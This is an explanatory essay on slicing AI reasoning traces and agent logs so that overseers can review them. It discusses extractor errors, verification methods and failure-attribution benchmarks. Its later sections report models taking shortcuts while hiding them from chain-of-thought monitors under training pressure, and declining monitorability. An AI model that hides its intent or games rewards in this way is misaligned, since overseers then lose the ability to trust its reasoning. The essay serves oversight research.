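An uncertain answer may mean that the argument slice has left out something that influenced the model. Liu and colleagues found that when a model was less sure of the words in its answer, more of the answer's measured dependence lay outside its semantic support. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because extra steps can hardly change the predictions of a model that is already almost certain. The measure also had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right.

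### How errors in links add up

A backward walk reaches a distant step only if the extractor has found every link on the way. If it finds each link with probability p, and the chances are independent, it keeps a step k links back on a single path with probability pᵏ:

| Chance of finding each link | 1 link back | 3 links | 6 links | 12 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
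| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Recall values of 0.90 and 0.97 are realistic, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had about that recall on MATH solutions. With a recall of 0.90 per link, an extractor still loses a premise six links back almost half the time. On average it keeps 4.2 of the six steps on that path, compared with 5.4 at 0.97. The steps furthest from the output are most at risk, and they are often where a fact or figure entered the trace.

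Independence is a simplification, because an extractor may do well on some traces and badly on others, for example if it overlooks links between distant steps. Suppose it finds 99% of the links in half the traces and 81% in the other half. The average is still 90%, but the extractor keeps a step six links back 61% of the time instead of 53%. In the harder traces, it keeps that step only 28% of the time. If reviewers are more likely to receive long and confusing traces, the average will overstate how well the tool works for them.

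Alternative paths also make a step less likely to be missed, because the extractor loses the step only if it misses a link on every path. If two separate six-link paths lead to the same step, an extractor with p = 0.90 keeps that step 78% of the time, and one with p = 0.97 keeps it 97% of the time. But a second path only helps keep the steps it passes through. In the refund trace, a mistaken arrow from the dates in step 4 directly to the approval would keep the dates in the slice, but not the miscount in step 5.

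Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on questions that require two to four facts. When they supplied the steps and asked only for the links, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 98.6% of the graphs exactly and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 77.8%. When the models also had to work out the steps, Llama recovered 78% of the links on two-fact questions and 34% on four-fact questions, while Claude recovered 92% and 81%. This harder task differs somewhat from slicing, because a slicer is given the text of the steps, but the results suggest that performance on short graphs is a poor guide to performance on long traces, especially for weaker models.

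The position of an error also matters. The two smallest models most often omitted a link into the final answer, partly because they copied the format of an example in the prompt. A backward walk starts at the answer, so this omission can remove a whole branch from the slice. Llama 3.1 70B's most common error was replacing a link between two steps with a shortcut, often directly to the answer. A slice from the answer could still include both steps, but a slice from the later step would miss the earlier one, which is its premise.

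A false link also brings in everything that the extra step depends on. If the extractor wrongly links the $432 of store credit in step 7 to the approval in step 10, steps 7 and 6 both enter the slice. In a long trace, one false link can add many more steps. Suppose the correct slice of a 156-step trace has 39 steps, and the trace contains an abandoned attempt of 40 steps, each building on the one before. One false link to the end of that attempt brings in all 40, and the slice's precision falls from 100% to 49%. If each of the 39 steps has a 1% chance of such a link, about a third of such traces will contain at least one.

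Reviewers can correct some of these errors if the tool shows why it included each step. Hajnal and Forgács suggest displaying the chain of dependences that led to a statement, so that a programmer can recognise and reject impossible chains. A reviewer who saw that step 7 was in the slice because of step 10 could check that the approval never uses $432, and dismiss steps 6 and 7 together. The display doesn't help when the tool misses a dependence, because there is no chain to show.

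### Ways to miss fewer steps

An overseer can lower the threshold for accepting a link, for example by running the extractor three times and keeping any link that appears at least once. If each run finds a true link 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. But if each run reports a particular false link 2% of the time, that link will be accepted almost 6% of the time. The real gain in recall would be smaller, since the same model reading the same text will tend to miss the same links. A final check for missing steps, like the one Chang and colleagues use for programs, may help more.

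Combining a static slice with a dynamic one makes sense because they serve different standards. For the refund trace with the results above, the combination would contain every step except step 7. As a list of steps to read, it can't omit anything that either slice includes. Running it is another matter. De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, in *Unions of Slices are not Slices*, give this program:

```
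1  x := 2
2  x := x + 1
3  y := x
4  x := 2
5  x := x + 1
6  z := x
```

Both y and z end up as 3. Lines 1, 2 and 3 are a valid slice for y, and lines 1, 5 and 6 are a valid slice for z. Combining the two slices gives z the value 4, because neither contains line 4, which resets x. Ordinary static slicers avoid this problem because they keep line 4, which line 5 really depends on. Dynamic slices for different inputs can interfere with each other even when each preserves the dependences of its own run.

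A correction in a trace works much like line 4. If a combined slice includes the proposal of store credit in step 6 but not its rejection in step 8, a reviewer or a model could wrongly think the proposal still stood. After combining two slices, a tool should therefore add every step's premises and any later step that withdraws one of them.

Ranking avoids a single cut-off, because the reviewer reads the most important steps first and stops when the verdict is clear. Reliable scores are hard to get, though. When Liu, Fu and Wu asked Llama 3.1 70B how confident it was in its answers, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one in 62% to 69% of pairs, depending on the method. Scoring answers by how often repeated runs agreed raised this to between 72% and 77%. The researchers also had the model answer each intermediate question several times. When the final answer was wrong, the least certain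 intermediate answer was the earliest mistake 70% of the time, although these graphs have so few steps that guessing would often succeed too. The tests used the correct graph and scored answers, so they don't show whether the method would work for links.

Scores could also come from agreement between separate traces. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges the dependency graphs of several traces for the same problem and records which traces contain each link. Two links count as the same if their steps and premises are close enough in meaning. A link that appears only in the flagged trace belongs near the top of the reviewer's list, since it may be the faulty inference.

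All these scores depend on the links being roughly right. Liu, Fu and Wu replaced the correct links in 446 graphs with Llama's imperfect ones. A method that computed its answers strictly along the links lost 5.8 points on a 100-point accuracy score, while one that only showed the links to the model lost 0.2. Reviewers may differ from models here, but it seems wise to give them the full trace with the slice as a guide.

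### Giving the model only the slice

An overseer who can re-run the model has a direct way to test a slice. The method is to give the model the problem and the steps in the slice, without the flagged output, and see whether it produces the same output again. Because outputs vary, the overseer needs repeated runs from three starting points:

```
full:   the problem and the whole trace
slice:  the problem and the slice
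none:   the problem alone
```

If the flagged output appears in 96 of 100 runs with the full trace, 94 with the slice and 20 with the problem alone, the slice contains most of what produced it. If the output instead appears in 93 runs with the problem alone, we learn almost nothing from the test, because an empty slice would have passed too.

The overseer also has to remove steps that state or nearly state the output. Otherwise the model can copy the answer, as it probably did when Liu and colleagues deleted off-path steps. In the refund trace, the overseer removes step 9 as well, so that the agent has to judge from the premises.

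This test works best on wrong outputs. Suppose the extractor missed step 5 and the slice contains only the price, the total, the rule and the dates. The agent has to count the days again. If it gets 37 and refuses, the overseer knows that the slice lacks something that led to the approval. The test is weaker on correct outputs, because the model can often make up for a missing step by redoing the calculation.

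A slice that passes the test may still be unsound, because the test shows only that the steps in the slice are enough to produce the output, and a sound slice has to guarantee more than that. For example, the slice may contain only one of two copies of the 30-day rule, or leave out the whole detour about store credit.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the slice may lack an important step or the model may be reacting to gaps in the text, which no longer reads like something it would have written. To tell which, the overseer can add the omitted steps back in groups. If one particular group restores the output, it probably contains the missing step. If any group of similar length does, the gaps are the more likely cause.

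### The cost of a missed step

How many doubtful steps to include depends on what a wrong verdict would cost. Let p be the probability that a step belongs in the slice, d the chance that leaving out a needed step leads the reviewer to the wrong verdict, and H the harm that a wrong verdict does. Including the step is worthwhile if

```
p × d × H  >  cost of reading the step
```

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten seconds on each step, so checking a step costs about $0.17. Let d be 1%. For the $480 refund, leaving out a needed step has an expected cost of $4.80, so the slice should include any step with more than about a 3.5% chance of being needed. If the goal were only to classify steps correctly, the threshold would be 50%.

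Now suppose that a trace of 156 steps contains 39 that belong with probability 0.9, 37 with probability 0.1, and 80 with probability 0.005. The table adds the cost of reading to the expected harm from the steps left out:

| Harm of a wrong verdict | Read 39 steps | Read 76 steps | Read all 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $7.32 | $12.75 | $26.00 |
| $480 | $26.18 | $14.59 | $26.00 |
| $50,000 | $2,056.50 | $212.67 | $26.00 |

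The short slice is cheapest for low-stakes verdicts and the longer one for the refund. When a wrong verdict would cost $50,000, the reviewer should read the whole trace, because even a step with a 0.5% chance of mattering is worth ten seconds of review.

These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to d, which nobody appears to have measured for reasoning traces. The calculation also assumes that reviewers read the hundredth step as carefully as the first. If their attention drops, each extra step makes them more likely to overlook the others, so the best slice is shorter than the table suggests.

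## Traces that record their own dependencies

Prose rarely states what each sentence depends on, so an overseer reading an ordinary trace has to infer the dependencies. A model can instead record them as it works, by listing each step's premises or by writing in a notation that software can check. Agent logs already contain part of this record because they include every tool call and its result. Following recorded dependencies backwards is as mechanical as slicing a program, but the slice can only be as accurate as the record.

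### Steps written as function calls

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, had models write each step like a call to a Python function, with a name, inputs and an output. They call this Program Trace Prompting. The prompt describes the functions and gives worked examples, but it contains no code for them, and no program runs. The model writes both the calls and their results. Asked whether the footballer Santi Cazorla could plausibly have scored a touchdown, it writes something like this:

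```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')       -> 'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown')  -> 'NFL football and rugby'
consistent_sports('soccer', 'NFL football and rugby')  -> False
```

The inputs of the third step are the outputs of the first two, so simple software can draw the arrows by matching values. It can also detect a value that has no source. If the first call returns "soccer" but the third receives "rugby", each step may look right by itself, but the answer will still be wrong. Cohen and Cohen labelled the traces that had led to wrong answers by hand. In 22% of them, the fault lay in the choice of steps or inputs rather than in any single step's output, most often because the model had copied a value from the wrong place.

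A Claude model from 2024 got 86.4% of answers right in this format and 85.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, averaged over 23 varied tasks. It did significantly worse with the format on two of them, falling from 53.3% to 40.0% at naming shapes from drawing instructions and from 96.3% to 87.9% at working out the order of objects from clues. Weaker models had more trouble, and four of the five open models tested lost 9 to 13 points on a sample of six tasks. The format also needs a person to define the functions and prepare examples for each kind of task, which is hard for an agent that may be asked for anything.

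### Translating a trace into a checkable language

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use one small formal language for all tasks. A language model translates the finished trace into it. Each step cites facts or earlier steps by number and has one of four types: ASSUME, COMPUTE, DEDUCE or CONCLUDE. Part of the refund trace might look like this, with dates given as days of the year:

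```
fact_1   refunds are allowed within 30 days
fact_2   bought on day 62, today is day 99
step_1   COMPUTE   days = 99 - 62, result 27   uses fact_2
step_2   DEDUCE    the request is in time      uses fact_1, step_1
step_3   CONCLUDE  approve the refund          uses step_2
```

Software evaluates the subtraction, gets 37, and reports the error. An ordinary slice would have left the reviewer to count the days. This works only if the translator writes out the subtraction, because "days = 27" gives the software nothing to evaluate.

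Software also checks that each cited premise comes earlier in the trace. For deductions, a language model judges whether the claim follows from the listed premises. Another model call extracts the facts and constraints from the problem before receiving the trace, so the trace can't lead it to omit a constraint that the trace violates. If a check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries again, for up to five rounds.

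With one Qwen3 reasoning model in every role, AIME problems solved rose from 25 to 27 out of 30, and success at planning a robot's route rose from 60% to 89%. Accuracy on questions about family relationships in short stories rose from 36% to 70%, but a simpler method in which the model questions its own draft did just as well. Software handled about 81% of the checks on calculation steps in the AIME problems but under 3% in the family stories, where a language model did nearly all the checking.

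On a separate set of school maths solutions, the checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. So a reviewer can't clear an output just because its trace passes the checker.

The links are also more reliable for calculations, which contain their own inputs like a line of code, than for deductions, whose premises are only a list that a model wrote. A deduction that lists an unnecessary premise will usually pass a check, because the claim still follows from the others. One that omits a necessary premise is more likely to fail, unless the checking model supplies the premise from general knowledge.

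*CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (Richardson, Feng and colleagues) translates traces into programs in which each step holds with some probability. One trace, about whether the members of The Police could make lawful arrests, has three steps: they were musicians (0.86), only law enforcement officers make lawful arrests (0.96), and the answer is therefore no (0.53). These figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The answer depends on all three steps, so its probability is 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53, or about 0.44.

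The program can also calculate how strongly the answer's probability responds to a small change in each step. The values are 0.83 for the last step, 0.51 for the first and 0.46 for the second, and a reviewer can use this ranking to decide which steps in a slice to read first. But multiplying probabilities lowers the scores of long arguments. In another example, a two-step case for "yes" scores 0.85 and a three-step case for "no" scores 0.79, although the average step for "no" is slightly more probable. The calculation also assumes that the model's stated links are correct, so it measures each step's influence within the program, which may differ from the step's influence on the model.

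### Building the answer from verified steps

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes audited traces, in which a model writes short claims and cites labelled passages of the source text for each. A separate verifier decides whether the text supports each claim. A final stage derives the answer using only the claims that pass, so a rejected claim can't enter the answer's slice.

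A further test hides the cited passages and asks the verifier again. It uses the KL divergence to compare how much evidence the claim needs with how much the passages provide:

```
needed:    KL( model's stated confidence ‖ verifier without the passages )
provided:  KL( verifier with the passages ‖ verifier without them )
```

Suppose the model states 90% confidence in a claim, and the verifier assigns it a probability of 60% with the passages and 5% without them. That confidence requires about 3.4 bits of evidence, but the passages provide about 1.7, so the test flags the claim.

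This comparison usually doesn't test whether the citation matters. If the first figure in each line is higher than the verifier's confidence without the passages, the comparison only checks whether the verifier, given the passages, is at least as confident as the model. For example, a claim stated with 90% confidence would pass if the verifier gave it 92% with the passages and 80% without, even though the passages then add little.

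Karim and colleagues ran the test on reading-comprehension questions, using a fixed 75% in place of the model's stated confidence. Only 21% of the traces passed. Those traces had right answers 83% of the time, compared with 62% for the flagged traces. Passing is a useful sign that the answer is right, but a reviewer would have had to look at almost four in five traces, most of which had right answers.

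### Whether the model uses the premises it cites

These checks all concern semantic support, so they do not establish that the model used the premises it cites. Karim and colleagues accept that a model could write a valid-looking trace as a rationalisation after the fact.

Cohen and Cohen demonstrated the problem by removing the first input of one of their own functions, consistent_sports, which left it comparing two sports while receiving only one. Accuracy should have collapsed, but it went from 97.4% to 98.4%, a difference well within chance, because the model was getting the missing sport from elsewhere in the trace. A slicer that followed the declared inputs would have left out the step that identified Cazorla's sport, although the answer depended on it.

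A model can also use the wrong source when the right one is available. Karim and colleagues gave small models two labelled values and asked for the first. With about a thousand tokens of filler text between the values, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right in none of 400 trials. When the researchers repeated the correct value every 128 tokens, it was right in 399. If such a model cited the first value but copied the second, a reader could spot the error only if the two values differed.

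To find hidden dependence of this kind, Cohen and Cohen define a modular step as one whose output depends only on its declared inputs:

```
P( output | step name, inputs )  =  P( output | everything written so far )
```

They took a trace, recomputed one step from its inputs alone, replaced the old output with the new one, and let the model write the rest. If the step was modular, the new traces should resemble the old ones in length, sequence of steps and accuracy. Interrupting a trace can also change it, so for suspicious steps they ran a control that cut the trace and restarted it without replacing anything.

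Most steps in the 12 language tasks passed. Only two were clearly non-modular, both in a task about finding translation errors. Steps in the more algorithmic tasks passed less often. Of the seven tested, one was non-modular, another probably was, and three remained unclear after the control.

These results are encouraging for stated dependencies, at least in narrow steps with worked examples to follow. But the test can't prove that a step is modular, and it could easily miss small influences because the development sets had only 30 examples per task. None of the steps had a significant effect on how often the final answer was right, so an overseer who checked citations only by watching the answer would have found nothing.

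### Computing each step from its premises alone

One reply to the objection is to run each step as a separate model call whose input contains only the premises that step cites. The output then can't depend on any other step, because no other step is in the input.

The guarantee rules out influence from uncited steps, but the model may still ignore a premise it was given, for instance because it knows the answer from training. For a slice, ruling out uncited influence is more useful than ensuring that the model uses every premise.

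Running each step in a separate call makes the model less accurate. Cohen and Cohen tested 16 kinds of step whose correct output ordinary code can compute. The model got 97.5% right within a trace and 91.0% in separate calls. Accuracy at rewriting an arithmetic expression fell from 93.3% to 73.3%, and no kind of step improved in isolation. If errors were independent, a chain of 11 steps, roughly the average for these tasks, would be error-free 76% of the time at the higher rate and 35% at the lower one. Some of the loss came from the model continuing past the step it had been asked for, which newer models may do less. Separate calls also cost more than writing the whole trace once.

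Isolating only some of the steps doesn't work well, because the hidden dependence can move to an extra step that isn't isolated. When Cohen and Cohen ran the sabotaged consistent_sports in isolation, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was 97.4%. After the isolated step gave a bad result, the model often called the function again, this time with the whole trace in view, and got the right answer.

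Even when a system isolates every step, some part of it still has to choose which steps to run and what to pass to them. In the refund case, a separate call could receive "30 days" and "27 days" and correctly find that the request is in time. But the agent that chose those inputs has read the whole conversation, and it may have left out a rule about opened goods because the customer was insistent. The isolated step would contain no trace of that. The choice of inputs acts like control dependence in a program, so a slice that follows only the inputs can show how the agent got each result but not why it asked for it.

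### What an agent's log records

Some of an agent's dependencies need no declaration. The log records the arguments of each tool call, the files the agent wrote and read, and the pages it visited, which HANSEL uses to select evidence for reviewers. Suppose the refund agent leaves this log:

```
1  open_page("refund policy")    -> "Refunds within 30 days ..."
2  get_order(5512)               -> total 480, bought 3 March
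3  approve_refund(5512, 480)     -> done
```

The amount in line 3 matches the total in line 2, which is good evidence that line 3 depends on line 2. Nothing in line 3 refers to the 30-day rule or the date, so a slice that followed only matching values would leave out line 1. The miscount isn't in the log because it happened in the reasoning between the calls. The log proves that the agent opened the policy page, but not that the policy affected its decision.

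*SIRCA* therefore mixes exact records with weaker clues. Its score for a link between two steps includes these terms:

| Clue | Most it can add |
|---|---|
| One step writes a file that the other reads | 0.35 |
| Overlapping words in the evidence for each step | 0.30 |
| Shared file or tool names | 0.25 |
| Both belong to the same tool call | 0.25 |
| Shared numbers | 0.15 |
| The steps are close together | 0.10 |

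The method scores a file passed from one step to another only slightly higher than similar wording in the two steps. It then multiplies this score by an estimate, based on a language model's judgements, of how far an error spread between the steps. A reviewer would be better served by seeing file links separately from wording links, since only the file links are recorded in the trace.

### The decisive step

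Methods that search failed runs generally look for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have led to success. *FALAT* allows for more than one, and defines a decisive set S as the smallest set of the agent's own decisions that satisfies this condition:

```
outcome( trace with the steps in S corrected )  =  expected outcome
```

Correcting a step leaves the earlier steps unchanged, but later steps may change in response. If more than one step qualifies on its own, the earliest is the decisive step. In the refund trace, correcting either step 5 or step 9 would lead to a refusal, so the decisive step is the miscount in step 5. CausalFlow does not resolve this ambiguity.

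The slice contains every step the outcome depends on, which is seven steps for the approval. Step 5 is the best place to start if the reviewer already knows the refund was wrong. Otherwise, step 5 alone doesn't help much, because "27 days" looks fine until the reviewer sees the dates in step 4. An output with nothing wrong has no decisive step, but a reviewer still needs its slice to confirm that it is sound.

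A failure can also come from a step the agent never took, such as looking up the policy. A slice can't include a step that didn't happen, so *SIRCA* adds hypothetical missing actions to its graph.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) counts a step as decisive if some replacement for it would lead to success, and then selects the earliest such step. Taken literally, this definition would often select the first step of a run. Replacing "Four units cost $120 each" with a reminder to count the days twice might well make the refund correct, even though nothing was wrong with the price. The paper's annotation rules avoid this problem by marking a step only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction.

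To test the labels, the annotators took 30 failed coding runs, corrected the marked step without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. This is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion that a correction would have helped. A control in which the agent restarted from the same point without the correction would make it stronger, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway.

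### Searching a log for the source of a failure

*FALAT* first has a model work out how the task should have gone, using the task and the wrong answer but not the steps in between. It uses this expectation to pick suspicious steps, then labels the links among them, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it, or never uses it. It drops errors that a later step corrected. A model then judges whether fixing each of the top three candidates would have made the run succeed, and compares the chosen candidate with its neighbours.

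*SIRCA* starts from a user's complaint or, if there is none, from a message that describes the failure. A model labels earlier steps as the origin of the error, as carriers of it, or as something else, and proposes repairs. Software then deletes the repaired steps from the graph and measures how much of the connection to the complaint disappears. A set of repairs fully qualifies only if at least 80% of the connection disappears. Neither method re-runs the agent.

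Wang and colleagues built TrajAudit for long coding runs, in which tool results make up about three quarters of the text. It keeps results that contain a code change or a word such as "error" or "fail", and folds the rest. A model reads the failed test, guesses where the run went wrong, and opens folded results as needed.

The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the annotated step. The ranges cover the different base models tested.

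| Method | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams of agents | 38–46% |
| *SIRCA* | The same 126 | 40–52% |
| *FALAT* | 58 longer runs by hand-built systems | 22–29% |
| *SIRCA* | The same 58 | 22–31% |
| TrajAudit | 102 coding runs, about 52 steps each | 40–56% |

The first four rows use the Who&When benchmark. *FALAT* and *SIRCA* ran on different base models, so the table doesn't show which is better. TrajAudit's 102 runs come from RootSE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built. They kept only runs with exactly one failing test, since several failures may have no single source. This probably makes the task easier than everyday debugging.

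All three methods beat their baselines. On RootSE, TrajAudit with its default model found the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best alternatives. A reviewer who read only the step a tool selected would still miss the decisive one about half the time, and more often on the longer Who&When runs. Reading the surrounding steps helps somewhat, since TrajAudit came within three steps in 65.7% of runs and *FALAT* came within five steps in at most 53.4% of the longer runs.

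Tracing dependencies accounts for only part of this performance. On the short runs, FALAT's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 37.3% without its labelled links, and to 31.7% without its layered summary of the log. TrajAudit doesn't build a dependency graph. Its accuracy dropped to 38.2% without folding and to 34.3% without the initial guess from the failed test. Choosing what to fold by keyword is cruder than slicing, because a file listing that an agent misread may contain no word like "error". However, the model can reopen anything that was folded.

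In 41% of the runs in RootSE, the agent made its decisive error while it was still locating what to change, before it had edited any code. A reviewer who looked only at the final edits would see the consequences of such an error but not its source.

Failures with several causes are harder to trace. *SIRCA* collected 50 runs from telecommunications work in which a user had complained, and annotated one or more root causes in each. Its method found 36% of the root causes in an average run, and only about 20% of the steps it named were root causes. For simpler methods that just had a model read the log, that share was 23%, but they found fewer of the root causes.

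### Finding decisions that nobody has flagged

A slice needs a starting point, and a long run may contain important choices that no user or monitor has noticed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can find such choices in software work and locate the evidence for them. Their benchmark has three parts:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the shortened document no longer specifies.
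- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but still pass its existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with semantic similarity, which changes the meaning of an evaluation score.
- **FeedbackTrace** takes 100 real sessions with coding agents and cuts each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to check.

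Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. In an agent's log, it groups each demand with the actions and responses that followed, and arranges these groups by task. In code, it groups conditions, operations and results, and follows explicit links one step out from the parts that match the requirements. Every item keeps its original text and location. The tool does all of this without a language model, and the monitor then judges what the evidence means. This separates recorded facts from interpretation, whereas *SIRCA*'s combined score mixes them.

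They tested eight models with the original material and with the organised evidence. Each part of the benchmark has three scores between 0 and 1 for finding decisions and evidence. Averaged over those scores and all eight models, the results were:

| | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| SilentSwap | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The tool improved 67 of the 72 individual scores, so the benefit is consistent, though moderate. FeedbackTrace is the closest of the three to reviewing an agent's trace, but monitors still often missed the decision or its evidence there. FeedbackTrace also covers only the choices that users objected to. If an agent dropped incomplete records from a dataset and the user never noticed, that decision would not be among the answers the monitor is supposed to find.

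## What a correct slice still leaves out

Even if a slice of the refund trace contains exactly the steps that the approval depends on, it leaves out any influence the agent didn't write down, any check it didn't make, and anything revealing it wrote about an idea it later dropped. A better extractor can't add these, because they are either absent from the trace or have no link to the approval.

### Influences the agent didn't write down

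If the refund agent approved the request because the customer sounded angry, but its trace mentioned only prices and dates, the slice would be a coherent argument that left out the real cause. The hidden hints in Liu and colleagues' experiments worked in much the same way.

One warning sign is a model that already has its answer before it starts to reason. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for this by stopping models before the first sentence of reasoning, and again after every sentence, and making them answer at once. Models often switched to another answer for a sentence or two and then switched back, so the researchers also counted changes in a smoothed version that ignores these brief switches. The smoothed results for the small model Qwen3-4B were:

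| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 |

Across all tasks, the answer changed in only 32% of cases. When it did change, the model wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after the last change.

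Choosing a tool is the task most like choosing to approve a refund, and the model almost always chose the same tool with and without reasoning. But many of those requests probably had one obvious tool, which would leave little to reason about. On the maths problems, the answer changed at least once in about three quarters of cases, so the written work seems to matter more there. The models were all fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters. On three much harder benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME problems, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

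An answer that stays the same doesn't prove that the later steps had no influence. A checking step that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if it had found one. Even if the refund agent leaned towards approval from the start, a correct count of 37 days could have made it refuse.

An overseer who can re-run the agent should therefore combine two tests. If the agent approves the refund in 90 of 100 runs without writing any reasoning, and still approves it after the overseer corrects step 5 to 37 days, most of the cause probably lies outside the trace. The overseer can then check the conversation by replacing the customer's angry message with a polite one and seeing whether the approvals stop. This applies dynamic slicing to the model's input instead of its reasoning. It won't find a cause in the model's training, such as a general habit of giving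 customers what they ask for, because there is no passage to change.

### Training that penalises admissions

Models can also learn to leave things out of their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper, researchers used a monitor of this reasoning as part of a model's training. A little of this training made agents behave better, but too much led them to hide their intent while still taking shortcuts at a significant rate.

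Google later did something similar by accident in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

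If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably what suppressed them.

A slice of one of those silent solutions could be exact and still not help an overseer find cheating. It would contain the steps that produced the solution, but no statement that the model is taking a shortcut. But almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts were still mentioned in its reasoning at the end of the run, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them.

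Developers can't fully prevent this by grading only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Also, because a model's output is conditioned on its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

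Some accidents of this kind seem to do little damage. OpenAI also graded its models' reasoning by mistake, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, largely accepts this conclusion, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

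### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

A model that needs fewer written steps can leave more of what matters out of its trace. If it can count the days without writing anything down, it doesn't need step 5, and a slice then can't show how it got the number wrong. A model can deliberately keep a motive out of its reasoning text only if it has some control over what it writes there.

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their reasoning was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, built by pairing benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, depending on the model. They often noted in their reasoning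 that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

This test measures whether a model can avoid a word on request, which is different from hiding a plan, so it may overestimate or underestimate the risk. It also came too late for some models. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

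By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

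The finding about reinforcement learning seems hard to reconcile with the March result, in which such training cut one small model's control score by more than a factor of ten. Perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards. The link with perplexity may be harder for developers to avoid, because a model's initial training usually aims to improve prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for that link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures.

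OpenAI's published description of GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, already reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the released model's reasoning compared with previous models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring relies on while testing leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they also found a decline, with many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

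If models do more of their work without writing it down, correct slices will explain less of what they do, although these studies did not measure slices. A model may also write misleading reasoning.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't training against one. The method improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including one trained against a monitor. The reward doesn't guarantee a useful slice, because a trace that gives its answer in the first sentence is very informative about the output but not about what led to it. However, Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning also became more relevant to the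 final answer, which is closer to what slicing requires.

### Checks the agent never made

The refund trace covers the price, the deadline and the form of payment, but the agent never checks that the customer sent the goods back. A reviewer could easily overlook this, because the steps in the slice lead sensibly from one to the next and none of them mentions the goods.

Programmers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. For a late request, the dynamic slice of the refund program left out the test at line 5 because the line that test controls never ran. If the program should have paid, the output is wrong because code that should have run did not, which is called an execution omission error.

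Relevant slicing addresses this by adding potential dependences to a dynamic slice. Line 8 potentially depends on the test at line 5 if all of these are true:

- the test ran before line 8;
- line 8 used a value of refund that the program had set before the test;
- another line could have changed refund before line 8 if the test had gone the other way.

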